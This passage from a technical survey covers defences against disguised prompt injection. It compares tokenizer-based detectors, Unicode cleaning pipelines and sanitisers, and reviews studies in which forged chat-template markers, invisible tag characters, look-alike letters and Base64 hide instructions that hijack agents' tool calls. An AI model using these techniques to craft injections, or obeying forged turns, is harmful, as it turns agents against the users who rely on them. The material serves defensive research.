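The paper does not state the false-alarm rate, but its other figures allow an estimate. With GPT-4o's tokenizer, accuracy was 99.6% for four of the five encodings when compared one at a time with the plain prompts. Since only the plain prompts were the same in all four comparisons, the errors were probably false alarms on those prompts. They made up half the texts in each comparison, so

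0.4% ÷ 0.5 = 0.8%

of ordinary prompts triggered the filter. The same calculation gives 0.4% to 1.2% across the four tokenizers. A service that receives a million harmless prompts a day would wrongly flag between 4,000 and 12,000 of them. That is too many to block outright, but a flag could send a prompt to a slower and more careful check.

Ordinary Chinese and Arabic also have few characters per token. To avoid flagging them, Zychlinski and Kainan add GPT-2's tokenizer, which often needs several tokens for one character in these scripts. They decode each token separately and add up the lengths of the decoded pieces. The total equals the text's length for plain English but is larger for Chinese or Arabic. For example, a three-character Chinese greeting takes six tokens, and each decodes to at least one character, so the total is at least twice the original length. This identifies the script,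 but the researchers did not test disguised text in either language.

The method suits fully encoded text but would probably miss the small alterations that Schulz and colleagues studied. If a misspelling adds two tokens to a 60-character sentence of 12 tokens, the average falls only from 5 characters per token to about 4.3. To find encoded passages inside ordinary text, Zychlinski and Kainan also apply the threshold to a short window, five tokens wide in one example, that moves through the message. They give no error rate for this version, which would probably flag many harmless names, web addresses and product codes.

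They did not test invisible characters either. A run of tag characters should fall well below the threshold, because each may need several tokens, but so would a harmless message of a few Welsh flag emoji, which are also encoded with tag characters.

### Comparing versions of the same text

A detector can also classify a message twice, once as it arrived and once after normalisation. In the loan emails of February 2026, only the normalised text would contain the whole word "funding". If the verdict changes from benign to malicious after normalisation, the invisible characters were probably hiding something. A detector that checked only the normalised text could catch the loan offer but would miss this evidence of disguise.

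*Unvalidated Trust* (Schwarz, 2025) gives a more general rule that software should treat decoded or transformed text as untrusted until it has classified the text again. However, the comparison works only for disguises that normalisation removes. A misspelled word consists of ordinary letters, so normalisation leaves it unchanged and the detector gives the same wrong result for both versions.

Developers can look for such weaknesses in advance with a parity test. Schwarz suggests comparing the token sequences of plain and altered text, then checking the filter end to end. If the detector and the large model use different tokenizers, a developer could run the same harmless and malicious sentences through both, with and without alterations, and note where the detector's tokenizer splits a word that the model's keeps whole.

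It is easy to compare how two tokenizers split a text, but finding out whether a difference matters requires checking the detector's output. A classifier may recognise an attack from the rest of the sentence even if one word is split into pieces. It may also miss an attack that both tokenizers split identically, because small models are worse at interpreting text than large ones.

*HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (Oblakov, Sadiekh and Kokuykin, 2026) describes a detector of the same name built from Qwen3-0.6B. The detector uses the vocabulary of the Qwen3 models, so it should split text the same way as a larger Qwen3 model it protects. But it also needed training for the task. When the researchers simply instructed the original Qwen3-0.6B to act as a detector, it missed 93% of the harmful requests in their main Russian test.

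### Training on disguised text

Oblakov and colleagues trained HiveTraceGuard-Pro on about 464,000 Russian and English examples, of which nearly 39,000 were disguised in one of eight ways. They disguised both harmful and harmless text so that the model would not learn to treat every odd spelling as an attack.

This only partly worked. On disguised Russian requests, the detector wrongly flagged 13.9% of the harmless ones and missed 12.3% of the harmful ones, compared with 1.6% and 4.1% on clean requests. The difference in false alarms is partly due to the choice of sentences, because the clean set included thousands of harmless requests that the researchers never disguised. The harmless requests that they did disguise already had a false-alarm rate of 5.3% in their original wording, so the disguises raised the rate less than threefold.

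People produce some of these disguises by accident. The detector flagged 26% of harmless requests typed in the wrong keyboard layout and 17% of harmless requests written in capitals.

The researchers tried six further rounds of training data, but improving either the detection of disguised attacks or the false alarm rate on harmless text repeatedly worsened the other. One round, which they did not adopt, reduced false alarms on wrong-layout text from 26.2% to 22.2% but raised the share of disguised harmful requests the detector missed from 9.7% to 11.6%.

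They couldn't tell whether the cause was the data or the size of the model, since all their versions had 0.6 billion parameters. Their comparison with other detectors on the same disguised requests suggests that size matters:

| Detector | Parameters | Harmless requests flagged | Harmful requests missed | Median time per check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiveTraceGuard-Pro | 0.6 billion | 13% | 13% | 14 ms |
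| Qwen3Guard-Gen | 0.6 billion | 12% | 21% | 37 ms |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen | 8 billion | 5% | 15% | 153 ms |
| YuFeng-XGuard-Reason | 0.6 billion | 5% | 31% | 17 ms |
| YuFeng-XGuard-Reason | 8 billion | 3% | 21% | 72 ms |

The comparison used separate test software, which gave slightly different rates for HiveTraceGuard-Pro. In both model families tested in two sizes, the larger model made fewer mistakes of both kinds but took about four times as long. HiveTraceGuard-Pro missed the fewest harmful requests of the five, but its makers wrote the test and used it during development.

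These figures are weak evidence of how well the detector catches hidden prompt injections. The test consists mainly of requests on harmful subjects such as drugs and weapons, and it has no text with zero-width characters, although the training data did. In a separate test without added disguises, the detector caught 99.9% of 4,417 Russian injections, but at least 27% of that set overlapped with its training data. It caught 91% of 156 injection attempts that the researchers had kept aside until the end.

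Meta instead modified the tokenizer in its current injection detector, which now resists fragmented tokens and inserted spaces, according to the model card, *Llama Prompt Guard 2 86M*. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the detector catches 97.5% of attacks in Meta's private English test, up from 21.2% for the previous version. However, Meta attributes the improvement to a new training objective and gives no separate figure for oddly split text. In its documentation, *Llama Prompt Guard 2*, Meta tells developers to switch to the new version, which is reasonable advice judging by the overall figures alone.

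High accuracy on disguised text can also reflect an easy test. The classifiers in Mashaido and Das (2026), *On the Geometric Limits of Transformer Defenses against Obfuscation Attacks*, distinguished clean, disguised and two other kinds of prompt with more than 99% accuracy, but the researchers had generated all the sentences from templates. They then measured the distances between prompts in one classifier's internal representation. Clean and disguised prompts were 24.34 units apart on average, but the closest such pair was only 1.02 apart, less than the average distance of 1.71 between two clean prompts. Mashaido and Das conclude that the classifier is fragile despite its accuracy. They may be right, but the 1.02 figure comes from a single pair, and because they applied the disguises at random, some "disguised" sentences may have barely changed.

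### Reading the large model's internal state

A detector can avoid this mismatch by using the protected model's own calculations. A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's internal values as the model processes text, so both work from the same tokens. *Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?* (2026) reports that a probe at a well-chosen layer detected injections under all five disguises tested, including zero-width spaces. The paper argues that early layers mostly represent the surface form of the text, so a probe there should be easier to fool. It recommends probes as an additional signal, not a complete defence. Probes also require access to the model's internals, which most developers who rent a model through an API don't have.

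*Latent Undertow* (2026) found that ordinary typos can also make probes fail. Retraining a probe on text with random typos, capitals and punctuation brought its detection rate to between 93.8% and 98.0%, depending on the kind of change, at a false-alarm rate of 1%.

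## Cleaning text before a filter or a model reads it

A detector has fewer disguises to recognise if other software removes them first. AWS and Microsoft (2026) recommend this. Microsoft sums it up as "normalize before you match" and also applies it to email before it reaches an AI assistant.

A careful pipeline has five steps:

1. Keep a copy of the raw text.
2. Rewrite the text in a chosen Unicode normal form.
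3. Map look-alike letters to the letters they resemble.
4. Remove or flag invisible characters.
5. Inspect the result.

The middle three steps can all damage ordinary writing, as a harmless test line shows. The line contains "café", "ＭＥＮＵ" in the full-width letters common in Japanese text, emojis of a woman cook and the Welsh flag, and the Persian word *nāme'i* ("a letter"). It has 30 code points, including four spaces and the accent in "café", which is stored separately from its letter.

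Eight of them are invisible. Six of these are the tag characters in the flag. One is a zero-width joiner, which combines the emoji for a woman and a frying pan into a cook. The last is a zero-width non-joiner, which keeps two letters of the Persian word from connecting.

### The raw copy

Without the raw text, nobody can later check whether a strange message contained something hidden, or test a better rule on it. A copy of the original should be kept out of the model's reach, and storing it needs some care. *enclawed* (Metere, 2026), for example, describes a hardened version of OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant that works through chat apps. Tests during development showed that line breaks inside a message could create false entries in the log.

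A program has to decode a message's format, such as HTML, before cleaning the text. HTML can represent an accent by a short code made of ASCII characters. The Unicode Consortium's *Normalization* notes that the letter "a" followed by such a code counts as normalised Unicode text, since it is all ASCII. The accent appears only when a program decodes the HTML, and an invisible character can be introduced the same way.

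### NFC and NFKC

Unicode often has several ways to store the same text. The letter é can be one code point (U+00E9) or two, an e followed by a combining accent (U+0301). These two forms are canonically equivalent, meaning they should always look and behave the same. Compatibility equivalence is looser and covers characters that represent the same letter or number but may look different, such as a full-width M and an ordinary one.

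The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Normalization Forms* (2026) defines four standard forms, of which NFC and NFKC are the most relevant here. To produce NFC, a program splits every composed character into its parts, puts any accents in a standard order, and recombines what it can. NFKC works the same way but also replaces compatibility characters with their plain counterparts during the splitting stage.

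In the test line, NFC merges the e and its accent, which leaves 29 code points, but does not change the full-width letters. NFKC also leaves 29 code points but turns "ＭＥＮＵ" into "MENU", which a keyword search can find.

NFKC can also change the meaning of a text. It turns 2⁵ into 25, although 2⁵ equals 32. The standard warns against applying it blindly to arbitrary text, and the consortium advises using NFC for general text and NFKC for identifiers such as usernames. NFKC can also make text much longer, since one Arabic character expands to 18, so an application should check length limits after normalization.

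Neither form removes any of the eight invisible characters. Normalisation replaces characters that have an equivalent and reorders combining marks. Tag characters and zero-width joiners have no equivalent and aren't combining marks, so they stay in the text. A related Unicode operation, NFKC_Casefold, deletes most invisible characters, but it also converts text to lower case and is meant for comparing identifiers. If a product's "normalisation" removes hidden text, its developers have added a deletion step to the standard forms.

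### Look-alike letters

The Latin a and the Cyrillic а look the same in most fonts, but Unicode treats them as unrelated letters, so no normal form converts one into the other. A pipeline needs a separate table to map such lookalikes. *DeBERTa-ConPara* (Mady, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses one that covers Cyrillic, Greek, full-width and decorative letters. With such a table, a developer can choose NFC, which preserves the superscript in 2⁵, and still convert "ＭＥＮＵ" to "MENU".

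A table that replaces lookalike letters with Latin ones can garble ordinary Cyrillic or Greek text. Every letter in the Russian word сор ("rubbish") looks like a Latin letter, so a simple table would turn the word into "cop". A pipeline can avoid most of this damage by converting only words that mix alphabets. It can also convert a separate copy of the text that only the detector reads.

### Invisible characters

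Different pipelines delete different sets of invisible characters. AWS's sample code deletes tag characters, Metere's sanitiser deletes zero-width characters, and Mady and colleagues delete both, along with accents. The test line comes out differently each time:

| Cleaning | Code points left | Change to the line |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | None |
| NFC | 29 | The e and its accent become one character |
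| NFKC | 29 | The same, and "ＭＥＮＵ" becomes "MENU" |
| Deleting tag characters | 24 | The Welsh flag becomes a black flag |
| Deleting zero-width characters | 28 | The cook becomes a woman and a frying pan, and "a letter" becomes "names of" |
| Converting look-alikes, then deleting accents and all invisible characters | 21 | All the damage above, and "café" becomes "cafe" |

The change to the Persian word is the most serious because it produces another real word, which gives a reader or a model no sign of a mistake. Accent removal can do similar harm in Hindi. The word "guru" consists of two consonants, each with a vowel sign that Unicode classes with the accents. Without those signs, the word reads "gar". Mady and colleagues worked only with English, where this problem doesn't arise.

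A pipeline can prevent most of this damage by checking the surrounding characters. It can keep tag characters that form a recognised flag, a joiner between two emoji, and a single joiner or non-joiner between letters of a script that uses them. With these exceptions and NFC normalisation, the test line keeps all 29 code points and looks as its author intended.

The exceptions leave little room for a hidden message. A recognised flag can spell only a code from a fixed list. Graves's zero-width encoding used eight invisible characters in a row for each letter, and ordinary writing doesn't need long runs of joiners. Such rules take more work than deleting a whole block, though, and someone has to update them as Unicode adds emoji.

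### Why removal may need repeating

Deleting characters can create new ones to delete. If a program removes "ab" from "aabb" in a single pass, the remaining letters form another "ab". AWS found that a commonly recommended piece of Java code for removing tag characters has this weakness.

Java stores each character above U+FFFF as two halves, called surrogates. If unpaired halves surround a complete tag character, deleting that character joins them into a new tag character. AWS's Java version therefore repeats the deletion until the text stops changing, and also deletes unpaired halves. Python stores each character whole, so one pass is enough.

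AWS's Java sample mistakes some complete characters for unpaired halves and deletes them, because it examines only the last 16 bits of each code point. The deleted characters include the symbols of Sutton SignWriting, a script for sign languages, and about 2,000 rare Chinese characters. The Python version does not have this fault.

Normalisation may need repeating after invisible characters are deleted. If a zero-width space stands between an e and its accent, NFC cannot combine them. Deleting the space puts them side by side, so the text is no longer in NFC. A second round of NFC fixes this, and it leaves text that is already in NFC unchanged.

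### One cleaned text for the filter and the model

If an application cleans a message for its filter but gives the model the raw version, an instruction in tag characters disappears before the filter checks the message. The filter approves the harmless remainder, and the model receives the instruction. This is worse than not cleaning the message, because a filter that checked the raw text might have detected the tag characters.

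The opposite mistake is to filter the raw text and clean it afterwards. A search for "funding" then misses the split word, and the cleaning restores it for the model. This can happen unintentionally, because some tokenizers apply NFKC or a similar step after the filter runs.

The text should therefore be cleaned before it is filtered, and nothing should change it between the filter and the model. A detector can also check other versions of the text, as long as it checks the exact version the model will receive.

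Joining pieces of text can also undo the cleaning. The Unicode Consortium warns that joining two normalised strings can produce one that is not normalised, for instance if the first ends in e and the second begins with an accent. An application that cleans an email's subject and body separately should check the text again after combining them into one prompt.

### The enclawed sanitiser

Metere's sanitiser also has five steps, but they differ from the five above:

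1. Replace control characters, except tabs, with a visible replacement symbol.
2. Delete characters that override the direction of writing.
3. Delete zero-width characters.
4. Put a warning label before any line that begins with a role name such as "system:".
5. Insert a zero-width character before any line of three backticks, so that the line cannot close a quoted block of code.

The sanitiser does not normalise Unicode, use a look-alike table or remove tag characters. By removing joiners, it would break the cook emoji and change the Persian word in the test line, but it would leave the six tag characters in the Welsh flag. This is a poor trade-off for most users, because joiners are more common than tag characters in harmless text.

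Running the third step before the fourth makes sense, because an invisible character inside a role name could otherwise hide the name from the search. However, a line break is a control character, and the paper exempts only tabs. If the code follows the description, the first step joins the whole message into one line. The last two steps look for text at the start of a line, so they could then find only text at the start of the message.

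Any later program that deletes zero-width characters, as Microsoft advises, would undo the fifth step, and a detector that treats such characters as suspicious could flag the sanitiser's own output. A visible change, such as a space or a label before the backticks, would avoid both problems.

Metere reports that the whole framework passed 356 tests, 95 of them simulated attacks. The tests show that the functions behave as intended, but they do not measure how often a model obeys injected text with and without the sanitiser. Metere does not claim that the sanitiser stops prompt injection completely.

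### Removing, escaping, rejecting or flagging

Software can handle an unexpected character by deleting it, replacing it with a visible code (escaping), refusing the whole message, or letting the text through with a warning.

| Response | Effect on a hidden instruction | Cost to harmless text | Where it fits best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove | The model never receives it | Words and emoji can change without notice | Text that a model will summarise or answer |
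| Escape | A person can see it, but the model may still decode it | Clutter | Approval screens and security analysis |
| Reject | The model never receives it | Some legitimate messages do not arrive | Fields that need only plain letters, such as tool names |
| Flag | The model receives it | None | Monitoring, or choosing messages for a slower check |

Escaping invisible characters doesn't make the instruction harmless, because a model that has learned Unicode code points can convert them back into letters, perhaps more easily than it could read the original characters.

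Amazon's Bedrock Guardrails, a service that checks prompts and responses, can be set to reject text with tag characters. AWS says this setting blocks messages but does not clean them, and advises developers to test it on their usual traffic for false alarms. One of the sample phrases in AWS's suggested settings ends like the code for the English flag emoji, so messages about football, which may contain that emoji, would be a good test.

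Microsoft recommends both removal and flagging, a combination that suits most applications that read mail from strangers. Rejection is more reasonable for a tool's description, because an honest developer can easily rewrite it.

### Cleaning at use and cleaning the training data

The best measurements of cleaning come from a related problem, detecting text written by AI. Mady and colleagues trained one classifier on raw text and another on cleaned text, then tested each on both raw and cleaned versions of 672,000 texts from RAID, a public benchmark. These are the shares of AI-written texts they caught at a false-alarm rate of 1%:

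| Training data | Raw input | Cleaned input |
|---|---|---|
| Raw | 93.78% | 96.57% |
| Cleaned | 79.48% | 94.52% |

Cleaning the input helped both classifiers. Cleaning the training data lowered performance by about 2 percentage points if the input was also cleaned and by 14 if it was not. RAID contains many disguised copies of the same texts, and cleaning made them identical to the originals. Removing duplicates then deleted about 35% of the RAID examples, so the classifier had no disguised text to train on.

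The benefit of cleaning the input is the more reliable finding, because each comparison uses the same trained classifier. The 2-point loss from cleaning the training data could easily be chance, because it comes from comparing two separately trained classifiers, and three training runs of a single configuration differed by as much as 10.68 points.

Almost all the improvement came from two of the benchmark's twelve categories, look-alike letters and zero-width spaces. For the classifier trained on raw text, cleaning the input raised detection from 85.78% to 96.98% for look-alike letters and from 73.80% to 96.98% for zero-width spaces. The paper's abstract reports much larger rises, from 11.05% and 1.12%, but those starting figures come from the classifier trained on cleaned text, so they exaggerate the benefit of cleaning the input.

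Cleaning the input made no measurable difference on two other collections without such disguises, so it seems harmless on ordinary English. A developer of a prompt injection detector could reasonably do the same, keeping disguised examples in the training data but cleaning messages before the detector reads them. But the study did not test injections, or any language that uses joiners legitimately.

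### Base64 and other visible encodings

Some disguises consist entirely of visible characters. Base64 turns every three bytes into four characters from a set of 64, so "menu" becomes "bWVudQ==". URL encoding writes a character as a percent sign and a number. Both use only ASCII, so every form of Unicode normalization leaves them unchanged, and there are no invisible characters to delete.

In *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision*, Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026) tested a scanner for product descriptions that shopping agents read. It caught instructions disguised with look-alike letters, zero-width characters, full-width letters and HTML codes, but missed those in Base64 or URL encoding. They report only whether the scanner caught each kind of disguise, not how often. They suggest adding a decoder for each encoding, decoding repeatedly until the text stops changing, and scanning every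 version.

It is safer to decode a copy of the text for the detector and leave the model's text unchanged, because Base64 has many legitimate uses, such as encoding images and digital signatures, and a program cannot always recognise it. The word "menu", for example, is valid Base64 for three meaningless bytes.

Maloyan (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, analyses a 2024 contest at SaTML, a conference on secure machine learning. Attackers tried to extract secrets from GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, each protected by system instructions, a Python filter and a second language model used as a filter. Maloyan sorts the successful methods into four classes: requests written as code, characters replaced by numbers, words split into pieces, and false contexts that made a forbidden request seem acceptable.

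According to Maloyan, normalisation neutralises the first three classes. Maloyan uses the term much more broadly than NFC or NFKC, to include decoding numbers, rejoining words and putting code into a standard format. The thesis gives no separate results for each class, so the claim is a judgement about which defence fits rather than a measured success rate. In some cases the request was readable and the model disguised the secret in its answer. Cleaning the input would not catch this, so the output filter needs to apply the same decoding.

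Cleaning doesn't remove false contexts because they are already written in plain text. Louck and colleagues tested a similar weakness with ordinary product descriptions, some of which claimed that the cheaper of two matching products had been discontinued and replaced by the more expensive one. These claims led Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite to choose the more expensive product 73.3% of the time, but Claude Opus 5 only 1.2% of the time.

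The researchers' defence asks the user to confirm when the agent chooses the more expensive of two matching products and the user has set no budget. It doesn't try to judge the text. In their test, this check exposed all 68 attacks, but it also interrupted all 16 honest requests for a premium product without a stated budget.

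## How much authority a control token gives to forged text

Cleaning removes invisible characters and look-alike letters but leaves ordinary characters alone. The markers in a chat template are short tags made of ordinary characters, so anyone can type one into a web page. If an agent fetches that page, cleaning may leave the tag unchanged, and the tokenizer then determines what the model receives.

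### One marker, two encodings

Qwen3 is a family of open-weight models, meaning anyone can download their parameters. In Qwen3, the 12-character marker that opens a turn can reach the model as either one control token or six ordinary tokens. Both versions decode to the same characters, so they look the same in a log, and a detector that reads only the text can't distinguish them.

The attacker controls only the characters, and whoever runs the server determines how they are encoded, perhaps without knowing it. Zhan, Song and colleagues (2026) found in *Same Bytes, Different Authority* that vLLM, a common program for running models, converts a marker inside a tool result into the control token. Hugging Face's tokenizers have a setting that encodes such markers as ordinary text, but on many models it misses some of them.

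A forged marker might deceive a model because the model recognises its spelling or because the tokenizer encodes it as a control token. If only the control token mattered, an operator could stop the attack by changing how the tokenizer encodes text from outside.

### What ChatInject measured

*ChatInject* (Chang, Jun and Lee, 2025) measured how much an attacker gains by imitating a chat template. It used AgentDojo, a benchmark that gives an agent simulated tasks in settings such as a bank or a Slack workspace and plants instructions in the tool results. An attack counted as successful only if the agent carried out every step of the planted task.

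Plainly worded injections succeeded an average of 5.18% of the time against six open-weight models. Wrapping the injections in each model's own template, so that part of the text seemed to come from the system and the rest from the user, raised the average to 32.05%. On InjecAgent, another benchmark for injected tool results, the average rose from 15.13% to 45.90%.

The averages hide large differences between models. On AgentDojo, the template raised the attack's success rate from 0.3% to 51.4% against GPT-oss, but only from 6.1% to 19.3% against Grok-2, whose template has few distinct markers. The template also reduced how many of the user's own tasks were completed. The largest Qwen3 model completed 50.9% of them when the injection was in plain words and 28.3% when it was in the template.

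These results can't separate the effect of a marker's spelling from that of its token identifier, because adding the template changed both. An experiment in the paper's appendix has the same problem. When the researchers rewrote the template in look-alike letters, the success rate against the Qwen3 model fell from 54.8% to 17.5%, the same as for plain words. But look-alike letters have different code points, so the template lost both its control tokens and its familiar spelling, and either loss could explain the fall.

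### Same characters, different tokens

Zhan and colleagues solved this by keeping the characters fixed and changing only the tokens. They could do this because they ran the models themselves and supplied the token identifiers directly, which a service that accepts only text doesn't allow.

The researchers used 400 cases each of two kinds of attack from InjecAgent. In "direct harm" cases, the attacker plants a request for a harmful action, and in "data stealing" cases, a request for the user's private data. The injected text was a forged turn that seemed to end the tool result and start a system message. They counted an attack as successful if the model's next output called the attacker's tool, without waiting for the harm itself.

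Each case had four main versions:

| Condition | Forged markers | What the model receives |
|---|---|---|
| Reserved | Genuine spelling | Control tokens |
| Split | Genuine spelling | Ordinary tokens |
| Matched | Genuine spelling | Control tokens, with extra tokens elsewhere |
| Plaintext | Role names in plain words | Ordinary tokens |

Comparing Reserved with Split would not fully isolate the effect of the control tokens. Splitting the markers removes those tokens, but it also makes the input 7 to 33 tokens longer, and Zheng and colleagues had found that unusual splits can weaken a model's performance. The Matched condition controls for length by keeping the control tokens and breaking up ordinary words at the start of the tool result until the input has as many tokens as in Split. Matched and Split then have the same characters and the same number of tokens, but only in Matched are the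 markers control tokens.

The researchers call the difference in success between these two conditions the identity gap:

identity gap = attack success under Matched − attack success under Split

For direct harm on GLM-4.5, the attack succeeded in 71.1% of cases under Matched and 11.1% under Split:

71.1 − 11.1 = 60.0 percentage points

Of the other two conditions, Reserved succeeded in 71.5% of cases and Plaintext in none. The control tokens account for 60.0 of those 71.5 percentage points, the template's appearance for 11.1, and the extra tokens for 0.4.

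### Results in four model families

| Model | Attack | Plaintext | Split | Matched | Reserved | Identity gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Direct harm | 51.6% | 39.7% | 97.8% | 98.2% | 58.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Data stealing | 53.4% | 49.1% | 99.2% | 99.5% | 50.2 |
| GLM-4.5 | Direct harm | 0.0% | 11.1% | 71.1% | 71.5% | 60.0 |
| GLM-4.5 | Data stealing | 8.0% | 27.2% | 92.7% | 92.3% | 65.5 |
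| Seed-OSS-36B | Direct harm | 31.1% | 26.2% | 84.8% | 85.0% | 58.6 |
| Seed-OSS-36B | Data stealing | 57.8% | 39.3% | 78.6% | 76.9% | 39.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | Direct harm | 20.4% | 75.3% | 83.4% | 84.8% | 8.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | Data stealing | 41.6% | 89.5% | 90.0% | 90.9% | 0.5 |

(Rounding explains why some gaps differ by 0.1 from the rates beside them.)

On three of the four families, the gap is between 39 and 66 points. When the forged template's markers were ordinary tokens, Llama and Seed-OSS even resisted it better than they resisted plain words. On these models, the template helped the attacker only if the server turned the markers into control tokens.

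The extra tokens can't explain the gap, because Matched stayed within 1.7 points of Reserved throughout. Zhan and colleagues also tested whether extra tokens mattered more right beside the marker. They did on Llama, where breaking up the text just after the marker lowered the attacker's score on direct harm by 14.5 points, but a gap of 44 points remained. Running Llama and Seed-OSS with a second program gave nearly the same gaps.

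The gaps were smaller on AgentDojo, where the agent has to complete the attacker's task. Over 409 pairs of user and attacker tasks, they averaged 10.3 points on Qwen3-8B and 6.8 on the larger Qwen3-32B. On Llama, which the researchers tested only on the banking tasks, attack success fell from 22.5% under Reserved to 6.7% under Split. An attack that succeeds 22.5% of the time can't lose 58 points, so the smaller gaps don't mean control tokens matter less in longer tasks. The attack on Llama lost about 70% of its success rate, compared with about 60% for direct harm on InjecAgent.

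### Why Qwen3-8B differs

On Qwen3-8B, the effect of the split markers came mostly from their spelling. Capitalising one letter in each marker kept its length and number of tokens the same but reduced the attacker's success by 39 points. On the other models, the same change made a difference of less than 10 points. Qwen3-8B evidently responds to the exact text of its own markers even when that text is split into pieces.

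It does so largely by reasoning. The model normally writes out a chain of reasoning before it acts. When the researchers switched this off, success under Split fell from 75.3% to 35.8% on direct harm, while success with the control tokens rose slightly. The identity gap therefore grew from 8.1 to 49.8 points. On Qwen3-32B, it grew from 17.6 to 34.7 points.

A control token therefore seems to work without the model reasoning about it, while the same marker in ordinary tokens often works only if the model can reason. Reasoning may not protect a model from forged turns, since it doubled the attacker's success in the Split condition.

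The gap on Qwen3-8B, 8 points in the original experiment, varied with the forged conversation. When Zhan and colleagues repeated the experiment with two other forged conversations, the gap was about zero for one and 18.8 points for the other. On Llama, the same two conversations gave gaps of 55 and 62 points, close to the original 58.

### An earlier experiment that found no effect

Deng, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Agent Hijacking via Structural Template Injection*, had already compared control tokens with split markers on Qwen3-8B and found almost no difference. When they broke each marker into single characters, the probability that the model would produce the attacker's tool call fell from 100.00% to 99.99%. When they removed the markers' brackets, it fell to 0.05%. They concluded that the attack depends on text that looks like a tag, not on particular tokens.

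A probability so close to 100% can hide a large change in the odds. If the odds fall tenfold, from 10,000:1 to 1,000:1, the probability falls only from 99.99% to 99.90%. Deng and colleagues had also selected attacks that worked with the template and failed without it, which made a starting probability near 100% more likely.

Zhan and colleagues took the same kind of measurement on their own cases. On Qwen3-8B, the average probability fell from 99.998% to 99.860%, which lowered the odds from about 50,000 to 1 to about 700 to 1. On Llama, the average probability fell from 95.5% to 55.7%. When they let Qwen3-8B respond normally and counted successful attacks, splitting the markers into characters lowered the success rate by 54 percentage points.

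Their version of the measurement also can't detect when a model would have called no tool, because it supplies the beginning of a tool call and checks which tool the model names. Most of the failed attacks on Qwen3-8B ended with no tool call. With reasoning on, the model called no tool in about 25% of the Split cases for direct harm, which accounts for nearly all the failures in those cases.

Deng and colleagues were still partly right about Qwen3-8B. The 54-point loss comes from splitting markers into single characters, which makes them harder to recognise. The loss was only 8 points when they were split into the tokenizer's usual pieces. An identity gap is the difference between results with a control token and with one particular alternative, and on this model the choice of alternative affects the gap more than the control token itself does.

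### The authority of a single vector

Each token identifier selects a vector, a list of numbers learned in training that the model uses in its calculations. A control token's authority might come from its vector or from something else about the sequence, such as the marker taking up one position instead of several.

To find out, Zhan and colleagues kept every token in place and replaced only the vectors at the positions of the forged markers. They ran this test on all 510 direct-harm cases in the benchmark:

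| Vector at the marker's position | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| The control token's own | 98.2% | 84.1% |
| That of a different control token | 96.1% | 86.9% |
| That of the most similar ordinary token | 98.4% | 78.2% |
| Average of the vectors for the marker's pieces | 58.4% | 76.9% |
| None replaced, marker split into pieces | 39.8% | 78.2% |

The first four Llama rows use the same number of positions, yet success ranges from 58.4% to 98.4%, so the difference must come from the vector. The particular identifier matters little, since another control token's vector works nearly as well. Even an ordinary token's vector has the full effect if it is similar enough. The tokenizer's list marks some entries as reserved, but the model responds only to the vector that an entry selects.

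Qwen3-8B provides weaker evidence because the control token made a difference of only about 6 points, and identical runs in this study could differ by as much as 1.4 points. A different control token's vector kept the attack at full strength on this model too, but the most similar ordinary vector did not.

An attacker can send only text and so cannot make these replacements. But adaptive attackers who search for other wordings can partly recover the effect, even when the server withholds the control tokens.

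### What instruction tuning adds

Control tokens seem to acquire much of this authority during instruction tuning. Zhan and colleagues compared three models before and after this training. A model that hasn't had it does not end its turn, so they could not count tool calls. They instead compared the scores, called logits, that a model gives to possible next tokens before it converts them into probabilities. They took the score for the attacker's tool minus the score for the user's tool and calculated how much this difference grew when the markers were control tokens:

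| Model | Before instruction tuning | After |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | +0.15 | +7.82 |
| Qwen3-8B | −0.46 | +0.68 |
| Seed-OSS-36B | −2.60 | +0.33 |

An increase of 0.68 roughly doubles the odds of the attacker's tool relative to the user's, and an increase of 7.82 multiplies them by about 2,500. A negative figure means the control tokens made the attacker's tool less likely. All three models clearly favoured the control tokens after instruction tuning, but none did before it.

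The figures agree in direction, but their sizes don't predict behaviour well. Seed-OSS has the smallest figure after tuning, even though control tokens gave an attacker a 58.6-point advantage on that model. The test gave every model the opening of a tool call in Qwen's format, which may have suited Seed-OSS badly.

Zhan and colleagues suggest that models learn to treat control tokens as reliable because in training these tokens appear only where a message really begins or ends. A model trained without forged tokens has not learned to treat them differently from real ones. This explanation fits the results, but the experiment doesn't test it directly. A developer could test it by adding forged control tokens to a model's training conversations and checking whether the gap shrinks.

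### When appearance is enough

Other studies find that a marker's appearance matters more. In *Nameless Tokenization*, which mainly audits tokenizers and proposes a way to prevent forgery, Yang, Jang and Lim (2026) also separated a marker's appearance from its identifier. They gave five open-weight models short tasks, such as deciding whether a review was positive, and added an instruction to output a fixed string. The attack counted as successful if the string appeared in the answer.

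With no markers, it succeeded 62.4% of the time. Markers in ordinary tokens raised this to 92.8%, and control tokens raised it to 99.9%. Appearance was thus worth 30.4 points and the identifier only 7.1. But after appearance had done its work, only 7.2 points were left to gain, so this is another measurement near its ceiling. (With a second wording of the injected instruction, the control tokens made no positive difference on average.)

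The picture changed when Yang and colleagues added a warning to the system message, telling the model to treat the user's message as data and ignore any instructions in it:

| Model | No markers | Markers as ordinary tokens | Markers as control tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.0% | 2.4% | 8.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.1% | 50.0% | 98.3% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 0.0% | 23.3% | 99.0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 65.2% | 41.2% | 45.9% |
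| GPT-OSS-20B | 99.0% | 100.0% | 98.3% |

The warning stopped nearly every attack on Gemma and none on GPT-OSS, so adding a control token made little difference on either model. On Llama and Ministral, the warning worked against plain instructions but failed almost completely against forged control tokens. A control token seems to matter most when the model would otherwise have resisted the instruction.

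Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, argue that models identify who is speaking mainly by style. They trained a probe of a model's internal values on identical web text placed inside different role markers, so it could learn only the effect of the markers. When they put real user messages inside tool-result markers, the probe still rated the text 76% to 88% likely to be a user's across four models. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak a file, the attack succeeded 2% of the time when the probe rated the command least like a user's and 70% of the time when the rating was most like a user's.

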